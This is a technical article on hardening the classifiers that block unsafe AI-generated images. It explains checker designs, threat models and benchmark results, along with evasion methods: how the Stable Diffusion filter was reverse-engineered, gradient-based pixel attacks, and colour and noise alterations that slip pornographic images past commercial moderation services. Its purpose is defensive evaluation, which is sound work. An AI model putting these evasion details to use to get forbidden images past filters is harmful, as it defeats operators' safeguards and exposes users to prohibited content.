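# Hardening the safety checkers that screen AI-generated images

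## What an output checker is and how it is evaded

An output checker is a classifier that inspects a generated image and either blocks it or lets it reach the user. Operators place one after a text-to-image model, which generates images from written prompts, because such a model can depict much of what its training images contained, including things the operator's policy forbids. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, was trained on a web collection that contains adult material. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* advises against using the model in products without added safety mechanisms.

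Some users want images that the policy forbids. Evasion means getting such an image past the checker. Hardening means changing the checker, or the system around it, so that evasion succeeds less often.

### One request, from prompt to picture

*InGuard* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba, describes the usual arrangement as two classifiers outside the generator. One reads the prompt before generation starts, and the other checks the finished image. The prompt filter has to run in real time, which pushes operators toward small language models and limits accuracy.

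If the filter lets the request through, a text encoder converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Many output checkers use CLIP's image encoder.

The generator then makes the picture by removing noise. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the principle. During training, developers mix each picture $x_0$ with random noise $n$ in growing proportion, so that at step $t$ the network receives

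$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls toward zero as $t$ rises. The network learns to predict $n$. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step, while the prompt's embedding steers the prediction. Early models needed around 1,000 steps, and later methods skip many of them. Anyone who has $x_t$ and the predicted noise can also solve the formula for $x_0$, which gives a rough guess at the finished picture partway through. An in-generation check, one that inspects the half-finished image, can work from that guess.

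Stable Diffusion does its denoising on a latent, a compressed version of the image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, the latent has 64 by 64 positions with four values each, so the network handles 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels, and the output checker then screens the picture. The user receives the picture if the checker allows it, and otherwise gets a refusal or, with Stable Diffusion's own checker, a black rectangle. Because every denoising step has already run, a blocked image costs the operator as much to make as a delivered one.

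Commercial services add layers to the same basic design. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, language-model checks screen a request before it reaches the image model. A separate model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and content policy, then examines all the text and pictures the user supplied, and later the finished image. It is not public whether the image model works by denoising. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to say whether the preceding model, Images 2.0, uses diffusion. The generation method makes little difference to an output checker, which receives ordinary pixels either way.

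### What the checker compares the image with

The simplest design needs no training of its own. The developer describes forbidden concepts in short phrases, runs them through CLIP's text encoder and stores the embeddings. The checker then computes each new image's CLIP embedding and measures how close it is to each stored one. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker works this way.

Other checkers also take their features from CLIP, but classify them with a small model, called a head, trained on labelled images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of image safety classifiers, tested two of these. One is the detector that the non-profit LAION uses to score its web datasets for sexual content. The other, MultiHeaded, has five heads, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and its developers trained it on only 800 generated pictures. A third classifier,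 Q16, falls between stored concepts and a trained head. It compares the image with two embeddings, for "morally positive" and "morally negative", which its developers tuned on a labelled image set. A head can learn distinctions that no short phrase captures, but only if they are present in its training images.

NudeNet does not use CLIP. It includes a detector that finds sexually explicit body parts in an image and a separate classifier that labels the whole image explicit or not. Its developers trained the classifier from scratch on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. This kind of detector shows the operator where the explicit content is, but it cannot detect hateful symbols or wounds.

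A vision-language moderator is a much larger model that reads an image together with a written policy and returns a verdict in text. Qu and colleagues gave three such models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, the definition of a forbidden category and asked them to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The models often answered in long sentences, so the team trained a small language model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and counted refusals as unsafe. The advantages of these moderators are that they can cover a broad range of content and that an operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph.

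The older designs are still in use. In September 2026, *InGuard* listed the Stable Diffusion checker, Q16, NudeNet and LAION's detector as examples of widely deployed checkers.

### The Stable Diffusion filter

The Stable Diffusion checker is worth taking apart because its whole decision rule fits on one line. Write $f(x)$ for the CLIP embedding of image $x$, a vector of 768 numbers, $c_i$ for the stored embedding of the $i$-th forbidden concept, and $t_i$ for that concept's threshold, the score above which the checker acts. The checker blocks $x$ if

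$$\cos\big(f(x), c_i\big) > t_i \quad \text{for at least one } i \in \{1,\dots,17\}$$

where the cosine similarity $\cos(a,b) = a\cdot b\,/\,(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$ is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. There is one refinement. The checker also stores three "special care" concepts, which describe children, and if the image is close enough to any of them, every $t_i$ drops by 0.01.

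The table works through the beach picture with invented scores and the real thresholds of three of the concepts.

| Concept | Score of the image | Normal threshold | Threshold after a special-care match |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.160 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| nude | 0.185 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| sex | 0.150 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Under the normal thresholds, no score is high enough to block the picture, so the user receives it. If there are children on the beach and the special-care rule applies, the threshold for "nude" drops by 0.01 and the score exceeds it. One match is enough to block the picture, even though it is harmless in both cases.

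In 2022, developers using the filter could read its code but not its list of concepts, which was published only as embeddings, without the words behind them. According to a note in Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, this was meant to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovering 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two nearly. When they reported this, the people responsible said instead that they had withheld the words to spare users explicit language.

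All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity, so violent and gory images passed without any attempt at evasion. Robustness training on the existing categories would not close this gap. Sexual images also got through. Rando and colleagues found that one plain request, which required no knowledge of the filter, evaded it about half the time. They attributed part of the weakness to the use of a single embedding for the whole image, which gives little weight to an unsafe part of a busy scene, and suggested checking the image's components separately.

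The filter also blocked harmless images. When the team asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen pictures is a tiny sample, and the team did not present it as a full evaluation, but it shows how an accident in CLIP's geometry can get a harmless image blocked. The developers had added the filter to the model's code only three days before the public release.

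### Errors, budgets and success rates

A false negative is an image that breaks the policy but that the checker allows, and a false positive is one that the policy permits but the checker blocks. Frequent false positives are commonly called overblocking. Raising the checker's threshold blocks fewer harmless images but lets more harmful ones through. Checkers also balance the two errors very differently. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%.

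These rates describe images that nobody tampered with. To measure resistance to tampering, researchers usually take an image $x$ and look for a small change $\Delta x$ that flips the verdict, under the constraint

$$\lVert \Delta x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

which says that no single pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. This limit is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, hard to notice in most pictures. Qu and colleagues used 0.01, which is about two and a half steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A checker that withstands the smaller budget may fail at the larger one, so a robustness figure without its budget says very little.

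Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the checker still classifies correctly. Qu and colleagues attacked only images that the checker had already classified correctly, so their figures leave out its original mistakes. A checker that is right on 70% of ordinary images, and still right on 60% of those after an attack, is right on 42% overall.

In that set-up the attack success rate is one minus robust accuracy. Elsewhere it can mean the share of all attempts that end in an allowed harmful image, or the share of images first judged unsafe that end up allowed, and the two can be far apart. In OpenAI's tests of its larger Images 2.5 model, 77.0% of the prompts meant to elicit violating images across all categories produced a safe picture, the safety system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% resulted in a violating image being shown. Counting only the requests that the system had to stop,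 the failure rate is 1.09 out of about 23, or nearly 5%. For sexual content the two measures are close, at 0.52% and 0.6%. For violent and non-violent wrongdoing they are 2.86% and roughly 22%, because the generator produced harmless images for most of those prompts and the safety system caught relatively few of the rest.

Neither figure accounts for repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a per-attempt rate still understates the chance that a persistent attacker will succeed.

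### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole checker, including its parameters, and can calculate how the verdict responds to each pixel. Anyone attacking an unmodified copy of the Stable Diffusion filter has this access, since its code and embeddings are public. A grey-box attacker knows part of the checker, for instance that it is built on CLIP but not how the operator trained the head. An attacker could realistically guess that a checker uses CLIP, since four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* do. A black-box attacker sees only the checker's decisions, as the user of a hosted service does.

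The level of access also limits what researchers can test. Qu and colleagues ran white-box attacks on two open vision-language models but not on GPT-4V, because OpenAI does not expose the internal quantities the attacks need. The lack of a result for GPT-4V is not evidence that it would have resisted them.

In a hosted service, the image goes straight from the generator to the checker, so the user cannot alter its pixels first. The user controls only the prompt and any uploaded picture, and can try again. Results for pixel perturbations therefore apply most directly to checkers that screen uploads, and less directly to those that screen newly generated images. For the latter, a more common cause of failure than altered pixels may be a kind of image that was rare in the checker's training data. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs often missed unsafe content in painted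 styles.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. A checker that stops last year's attacks may still fail against someone who knows how it has changed. OpenAI notes a similar limit on its own figures, which apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

### What hardening covers, and its price

The most obvious way to harden a checker is to retrain its classifier on generated, altered and deliberately misleading images. An operator can also run several different detectors, add a vision-language moderator, scan parts of the image separately, or check the prompt and the partly generated image. Without changing the classifier, the operator can adjust its thresholds or tell users less about why an image was blocked. All these measures assume that the operator controls the checker, but someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, can delete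 the checker.

Output checkers add delay and expense, and they wrongly block some pictures. When Qu and colleagues classified a thousand images with GPT-4V, it took about 50 minutes and cost about $20, or three seconds and two cents per image. The Next Web put the price of an Images 2.0 picture at $0.04 to $0.35, and OpenAI's newer Images 2.6 can produce one in as little as six seconds. Vision-language models have changed a good deal since, but at the 2024 rates, checking every picture would add half to both the lowest price and the shortest wait.

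The harm from wrongly blocking images is harder to measure, but it matters because so many images are made. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If nearly all of those are permissible, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point would block about 40 million more harmless images every week.

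## Choosing the attacker to defend against and measuring the starting point

An operator who wants to harden a checker has to decide which attackers it should withstand, then measure how often it fails now. Security researchers record this decision in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs designed to fool a classifier, argues that a defence without a threat model often makes claims that no experiment could disprove.

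### What the attacker controls

Most research on fooling image classifiers assumes, often implicitly, that the attacker can edit pixels directly. Users of a hosted generator cannot edit its output before the check, so testing the checker on edited images measures a different threat from testing it with prompts sent through the generator.

| Where the checker sits | What the attacker can change | What a realistic test uses |
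|---|---|---|
| Behind a hosted generator | The prompt, any input picture, the number of attempts | Prompts, run through the whole system |
| On pictures that users upload for editing | Every pixel of the upload | Altered pictures |
| On a platform where people post images made elsewhere | Every pixel | Altered pictures |

One model can face both kinds of attacker. OpenAI's monitor, for example, screens uploads as well as generated images, so a weakness to altered pixels matters there too.

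What the attacker knows is a separate choice from what the attacker can do. *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on a defence for text-to-image models, assumes an attacker who can only write prompts but has the generator's parameters and full knowledge of the deployed defences. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming this much knowledge by default, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A checker that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who can do the same things but knows less, while the reverse may not be true.

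A usable threat model for a hosted generator might set a maximum rate at which a user can obtain a sexual image, assuming the user can send any prompt, knows which checker the operator runs, and may try a hundred times. Each of these details determines part of the test.

### A written policy and labelled images

The baseline needs images that people have labelled against a written policy, and the policy's wording can greatly change the labels. Google's image moderation model, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), has a default policy on violence that forbids only "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence". UnsafeBench, the benchmark of Qu and colleagues, used a broader definition from OpenAI's policy for its DALL·E generator, which covered violent acts in general. Google's team relabelled UnsafeBench images under its own policies before testing the model on them. So many violent and dangerous images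 became permissible that the team dropped its usual combined score for those categories and reported mainly how often each checker wrongly flagged a permissible image. An operator that uses a benchmark's images should therefore relabel them under its own policy.

UnsafeBench is still a useful model of how to build such a set. Qu and colleagues turned the definitions of the 11 forbidden categories in OpenAI's policy into 158 search phrases, partly with a language model's help. The searches returned 12,932 images: 5,815 from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, and 7,117 from Lexica, a gallery of generated pictures. Two of the researchers labelled each image safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third labelled those they disagreed on. They then gave each unsafe image a category. Removing the 2,786 unusable images left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. Most of the generated images came from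 Stable Diffusion, so an operator running another generator would need to make and label new ones.

The labellers often disagreed. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of images on which labellers agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. UnsafeBench's kappa was 0.47. With its mix of safe, unsafe and unusable images, chance alone would produce agreement on about 37% of them, so 0.47 means that two labellers agreed on roughly two images in three.

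Labellers agree much less on some categories than on others. In *RISE* (2026), a study that tests commercial generators, three labellers judged 433 images from DALL·E 3, and kappa was 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate. Agreement was higher on a narrower question in *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where three labellers decided whether generated images carried a message from a fixed list of hateful ones, and kappa was 0.783. The images differed too, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests replacing "is this hateful?" in the policy with a list of things to look for.

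Who labels the images also matters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of generated images from people of different backgrounds and from raters applying a policy. Black raters' bias ratings were closer to the policy raters' than those of other groups were. The team did not record the policy raters' backgrounds, so it could not separate the effect of policy expertise from that of lived experience. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted generated images that they considered harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them safe. Some of that disagreement arises because the model's default policies cover only sexual, violent and dangerous content.

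### Automatic labels and the 400-image comparison

Labelling by hand is slow, so many studies let a checker label the images. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, which compares the safety of different kinds of image generator, tested three candidates for that job. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.786, and discussed their disagreements until they had one label per image. The checkers agreed with those labels as follows:

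| Checker | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in checker | 59.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 73.5% |
| Moderation API, a hosted service | 89.2% |

The ranking is clear, but the agreement figures are not miss rates. The built-in checker looks only for sexual content, while the study's prompts also asked for violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, so some of the checker's errors probably come from images it was never designed to flag. The figures also combine missed images with false alarms, and an operator needs to know which of the two to fix.

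Other automatic labellers do somewhat worse than the best of these. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), automatic labels matched the majority vote of three people on 81% of 1,000 generated images. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), a vision-language model matched the human majority on 62.2% of images with four labels, and on 82.6% with "safe" and "partial" merged.

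Errors of this size matter most when the failure rate is low. OpenAI reported a 1.09% failure rate for Images 2.5 based on automated labels, which it warns may contain errors. A judge that wrongly labeled one in a hundred harmless images as harmful could produce a similar rate without any real failures.

*RISE* corrects the automatic judge's rate using a sample of images labeled by people. It multiplies the share of images the judge flags by the share of its flags that people confirm in the sample. If the judge flags 5% of images and people confirm 60% of the flags, the estimate is 3%. This corrects only for false alarms. To estimate how many unsafe images the judge missed, people also have to label some of the images it passed.

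### Results by category

An overall score can hide a category in which the checker hardly works. Qu and colleagues scored their eight classifiers with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives F1 for four of the 11 categories, with a dash where the classifier does not cover the category. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are the two open vision-language models in the study.

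| Classifier | Sexual, web images | Sexual, generated | Violence, generated | Self-harm, generated | Hate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | – | 0.612 | 0.521 | 0.336 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.533 | – | 0.225 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – | – |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.632 | 0.663 | 0.169 |
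| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.629 | 0.383 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.712 | 0.613 | 0.254 |

GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.709, but no classifier scored above 0.34 on generated hateful images. On sexual content, five of the seven classifiers did worse on generated pictures than on web images. The team attributed much of the drop in the conventional classifiers' scores to painted styles and grids of several small pictures. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, did better on them than on web images.

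Even within one category, F1 does not show whether a checker tends to miss unsafe images or block safe ones. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested NudeNet and Q16 on pictures from Stable Diffusion. NudeNet was right 99.6% of the time when it flagged an image as nude, but it found only 56.9% of the nude images, and Q16 found 5.8%. An operator who judged NudeNet by complaints about wrongly blocked pictures would not notice the nude images it missed.

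Precision, the share of flagged images that are actually unsafe, also depends on how common unsafe images are. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On a set like UnsafeBench, where 40% of the images are unsafe, its precision is 92%. If only 1% of the images a service generates are unsafe, precision falls to 15%. The baseline therefore needs a sample of ordinary requests as well as the set designed to elicit violations.

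### Pixel attacks on seven checkers

Qu and colleagues also measured robustness, for every classifier except GPT-4V. They drew 500 images that the classifier had judged correctly, repeated the draw three times, and altered the images within a perturbation budget of 0.01. One alteration was random noise. The other three use the classifier's own parameters to work out which way to move each pixel: FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes up to 100 small steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each, and DeepFool looks for the shortest route to a changed verdict. These are the robust accuracies on generated images:

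| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.999 | 0.313 | 0.001 | 0.115 | 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.999 | 0.474 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.408 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.999 | 0.353 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.355 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.451 | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.444 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.290 |
| LLaVA | 0.959 | 0.648 | 0.587 | 0.469 | 0.666 |
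| InstructBLIP | 0.999 | 0.648 | 0.565 | 0.324 | 0.634 |

PGD reversed almost every verdict of the five conventional checkers, on both web and generated images. Their averages, which run from 0.29 to 0.51 across the two halves of the dataset, overstate their resistance because most of each score comes from the random-noise column. A checker that ignores random noise but fails completely against all three attacks still averages 0.25, so NudeNet's 0.290 is close to the worst possible result.

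An attacker does not pick an attack at random. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for such tests, argues that even the worst column can flatter a defence, because the attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the checker is still right about image $i$ after attack $k$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ images and $K$ attacks,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_k c_{ik} \;\le\; \min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{ik} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{ik}$$

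The left-hand side is the accuracy against a determined attacker, the middle is the worst column, and the right-hand side is the published average. Goodfellow's example has two images and two attacks, and each attack fools the checker on a different image. Either attack alone leaves robust accuracy at 50%, and together they reduce it to zero.

LLaVA averages 0.666 on generated images, and its worst column is 0.469. Without results for individual images, its robust accuracy against an attacker who tries every attack could be anywhere from 0 to 0.469. DeepFool also fooled LLaVA more often than PGD did at the same budget, so PGD must have missed changes that would have worked. Carlini and colleagues warn that standard attacks with default settings often underperform against models they were not tuned for. The figures for vision-language models are therefore upper limits, including the much higher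 ones that Qu and colleagues reported for PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA they retrained on their own images.

The attacks also tried to flip labels from safe to unsafe as well as from unsafe to safe. Only the second is evasion, and the published table does not separate them.

The PGD column shows a real danger for an operator who screens uploads, if attackers can get a copy of the checker. Its relevance to a hosted generator is less certain. Carlini and colleagues think that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a user who writes prompts cannot choose changes of two or three colour steps at particular pixels. Random noise of that size almost never changed a verdict, so accidental variation on that scale should not help the user much either. Prompts produce different pictures altogether, and testing how a checker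 handles those pictures requires generating them.

### The audit of three commercial services

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) audited OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch using about 600,000 queries, without access to the models themselves. It tested all three services on the same 1,000 pornographic images. The researchers applied seven ordinary alterations, three that change an image's colours and four that blur it or add noise, and counted an attack as successful when a service flagged the original image but passed the altered one.

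| Service | Originals flagged | Attack success, three colour changes | Attack success, one of the noise alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.2% | 1.77% to 43.97% | 45.53% |
| Google | 98.5% | 0.81% to 6.29% | 31.68% |
| OpenAI | 91.2% | 1.32% to 8.11% | 30.37% |

The noise results cover only images that stayed fairly similar to the originals. This limit is necessary because enough noise makes any picture stop being pornographic, and a checker is then right to pass it. When the team removed the limit for OpenAI's service, one kind of noise eventually changed the verdict on every image, but that is weak evidence about how robust the service is.

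OpenAI's service let through 88 of the 1,000 original images, which its attack success rate leaves out. The worst colour change got about 74 more through, so around 16% would pass if the service still missed all of the original 88. The same calculation gives about 46% for Amazon and 8% for Google. The comparison also depends on the cut-off for "unsafe" that the researchers chose for Amazon and Google, whose services return labels or likelihoods instead of a yes or no.

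OpenAI's service was weaker on other material. The most effective colour change made it pass 34.66% of the sexual, violent and self-harm images in UnsafeBench that it had originally flagged. Self-harm was the most vulnerable category across all the alterations. According to its documentation, the service checks for hate and harassment only in text. An operator whose policy forbids hateful images would find that gap in the first step of a baseline measurement, before trying any attack.

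These figures apply directly to platforms that screen uploads, but they do not predict how often a generator's user would succeed. The audit used finished images from existing datasets, whereas a generator's user would have to get the same effect with a prompt that first passes the prompt filter. Where a prompt can influence colour or texture, the results are a reason to include such pictures in the labelled set.

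### Running the test through the generator

A generator can produce many different images from one prompt, so each prompt has a probability of producing an unsafe image. *DiSCO* (2026), a paper on a defence that rewrites prompts, focuses on prompts for which at least half of the system's images are unsafe. That threshold is too lenient for a baseline, because a user can rerun a prompt until it produces an unsafe image. Leng and colleagues generated ten images for each of 1,184 prompts and recorded the share that were unsafe, so prompts that seldom produce an unsafe image still count.

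They also switched off the models' external safety filters while generating, and an operator who wants to harden the output checker should do the same for part of the test. OpenAI's "blocked" column combines requests refused before generation with pictures stopped afterwards, so readers can't tell how much of the blocking the output check does. With the filters off, people can label everything the generator produces, and the operator can run the checker on all of it. A second run with every layer on measures what users would receive.

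A checker's test results apply to the generator used in the test. Leng and colleagues found that 80% of the images Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from 50 crude, complicated prompts were garbled or filled with text. The Moderation API labelled nearly all the damaged images in this test safe. Janus Pro, a language model that also generates images, produced no damaged ones. Switching to a generator that understands prompts better can therefore expose an unchanged checker to many more unsafe pictures. The prompt's language can have the same effect. Given a set of unsafe prompts in Chinese, the two Stable Diffusion models they tested produced no unsafe images, while Janus Pro produced them about 20% of the time.

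Testing through the generator can also reveal failures that no pixel test would. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, attackers with full access to an open generator made 1,860 images, 84.5% of which carried a hateful message. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker blocked 3.0% of all the images.

Finally, each category needs enough prompts. OpenAI reported that none of its extremism prompts led to a violating image with Images 2.5. The other percentages in that category are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests that the set had only 39 prompts. With no failures in 39 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures.

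## Training the checker on generated, altered and adversarial images

Once the baseline shows which images a checker gets wrong, an operator can train it on more images like them. These can be generated images, copies of existing training images with ordinary alterations, or images that an algorithm has altered to fool the checker. Each type guards against different failures, and improving the checker against one kind of failure often doesn't help with another.

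### Generated images

Photographs and generated images differ even when they show the same thing. Qu and colleagues found that the generated half of UnsafeBench was noisier and more complex than the web half, and that the two halves formed separate groups among the CLIP embeddings. A checker trained only on photographs learns to separate safe photographs from unsafe ones, but where it draws the line for other kinds of images is largely accidental.

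The team suspected that painted styles and grids of small pictures caused many of the misses, and tested this on 40 unsafe web photographs, half sexual and half violent. NudeNet and LAION's detector had judged the sexual ones correctly, and Q16 the violent ones. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to repaint each photograph as an oil painting at six strengths, and turned each into grids of 4, 9 and 16 parts. After they checked the copies by eye for changed content, 17 photographs and 153 copies remained. The checkers generally became less accurate as the painted style grew stronger and the grid finer. The sample is small, but the subject stays the same while the style changes, so the test gives better evidence of the cause than comparing two different image collections would.

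Generated images are also easier to attack. The conventional checkers tended to classify them with lower confidence, which puts them closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so a smaller change to the image can flip the result. Six of the seven checkers had lower average robust accuracy on generated images than on web images. One of the six, MultiHeaded, was trained only on generated images. It was more accurate on generated sexual images than on web ones, but its average robust accuracy was 0.408 on generated images and 0.507 on web images. Training on generated images can therefore make a checker more accurate without making it harder to fool.

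### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues went on to build a checker that had seen both kinds of image. PerspectiveVision is LLaVA, one of the open vision-language models in their benchmark, retrained on 80% of UnsafeBench, or about 8,100 images. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W$ as it is and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

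The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, so they have few entries. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction has about 65,000.

Each training example consists of an image, a prompt and the correct answer. The prompt contains a policy listing unsafe categories, and the answer gives a verdict and, for an unsafe image, the category. For every image, the team removed some irrelevant categories at random and shuffled the rest to keep the model from overfitting to one fixed list. They also paired unsafe images with policies that did not cover them and labeled these pairs "safe", because a sexual image, for instance, is acceptable under a policy that forbids only spam. These pairs train the model to apply whatever policy the prompt contains, which helps operators who expect to edit the policy later.

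For comparison, the team trained two checkers that need less compute on the same images. Linear probing adds a small head to CLIP for each of the 11 categories. Prompt learning tunes a text embedding for each category and compares images with it, much as Q16 does. The table gives F1 scores on the held-out fifth of UnsafeBench, on the 800 generated pictures from MultiHeaded's training set, and averaged over five outside datasets, including MultiHeaded's.

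| Checker | UnsafeBench, held out | MultiHeaded's pictures | Mean of five outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with linear probing | 0.859 | 0.654 | 0.703 |
| CLIP with prompt learning | 0.687 | 0.500 | 0.802 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.675 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V, not retrained | 0.717 | 0.577 | 0.789 |

The last column is the plain mean of the five published scores. The study's own averages are somewhat higher, at 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the two models are close by either measure. A linear head on CLIP matched the retrained LLaVA on images from the same source as the training data but did worse on images from elsewhere. An operator who tests only on held-out images from that source would choose the cheaper model and find out later that it generalises worse.

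On MultiHeaded's generated images, PerspectiveVision and the linear head both beat GPT-4V, which supports adding generated images to the training set. Prompt learning used the same images and did worse than GPT-4V, so the images alone do not guarantee a gain.

### Whether PerspectiveVision is robust

The more striking result concerns attacks. Qu and colleagues attacked PerspectiveVision in the same way as the other checkers, with a budget of 0.01. These are the robust accuracies:

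| Test images | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, held out | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| MultiHeaded's pictures | 0.966 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.912 |

LLaVA averaged between 0.666 and 0.725 before the retraining. The averages still include random noise, but even the worst columns, 0.926 and 0.884, are far above anything else in the benchmark. The retraining included no adversarial images, so either it made the model robust as a side effect, or the attack was too weak to find the changes that would have fooled the model.

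Qu and colleagues observed that attacks succeeded mostly on images that a checker had judged with low confidence. Retraining LLaVA on 8,100 labelled examples probably made its verdicts more confident, and reversing a more confident verdict takes a larger change to the image.

The evidence for a weak attack looks stronger. LLaVA's image encoder is a version of CLIP, and ordinary CLIP encoders have almost no resistance to optimised changes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of them had 0.0% robust accuracy on everyday image classification when attacked with a budget of 2/255, which is smaller than 0.01. PGD at 0.01 also reversed almost every verdict of the simple checkers built on CLIP.

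The small effect of extra attack steps on PerspectiveVision is another warning sign. Going from the single step of FGSM to the 100 steps of PGD cut Q16's robust accuracy on generated images from 0.313 to 0.001, but cut PerspectiveVision's by only about three percentage points. That could mean that there were few errors left to find, or that the attack was optimizing an objective that poorly matched the model's verdict. The second explanation is possible because an attack on a vision-language model has to push it toward a particular written answer, and retraining changed the form of LLaVA's answers.

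Three checks that Croce and colleagues ran on their own robust encoder could separate these explanations. They raised the budget until robust accuracy reached zero, which shows that the attack can succeed. They increased the steps from 50 to 1,000, and robust accuracy stayed at 74.3%. They also ran an attack that needs no access to the model's internals, in case those were misleading the main attack, and found no further failures with 5,000 queries per image. An operator can rely on PerspectiveVision's better accuracy on generated images but should treat 0.952 as an upper limit on its robustness until somebody runs such checks on it.

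### Ordinary altered copies

Augmentation means training on altered copies of an image while keeping its label. The developer draws an alteration $T$ at random from a list and trains the checker $h_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to minimise its average error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{T}\; L\big(h_\theta(T(x)),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the checker's answer gets worse. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means averaging, first over the alterations and then over the images.

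The choice of altered copies for training depends on where the checker sits. If it screens a generator's output, the copies should resemble what that generator can produce. An operator could start with the oil paintings and grids from the experiment by Qu and colleagues, then add cartoons, sketches or whatever styles users request most. On a platform that accepts uploads, the training set should include the recoloured, blurred and noisy copies that Alecci and colleagues tested on the commercial services, along with copies altered by everyday handling such as resizing and compression. A checker that runs during generation also needs copies at many noise levels.

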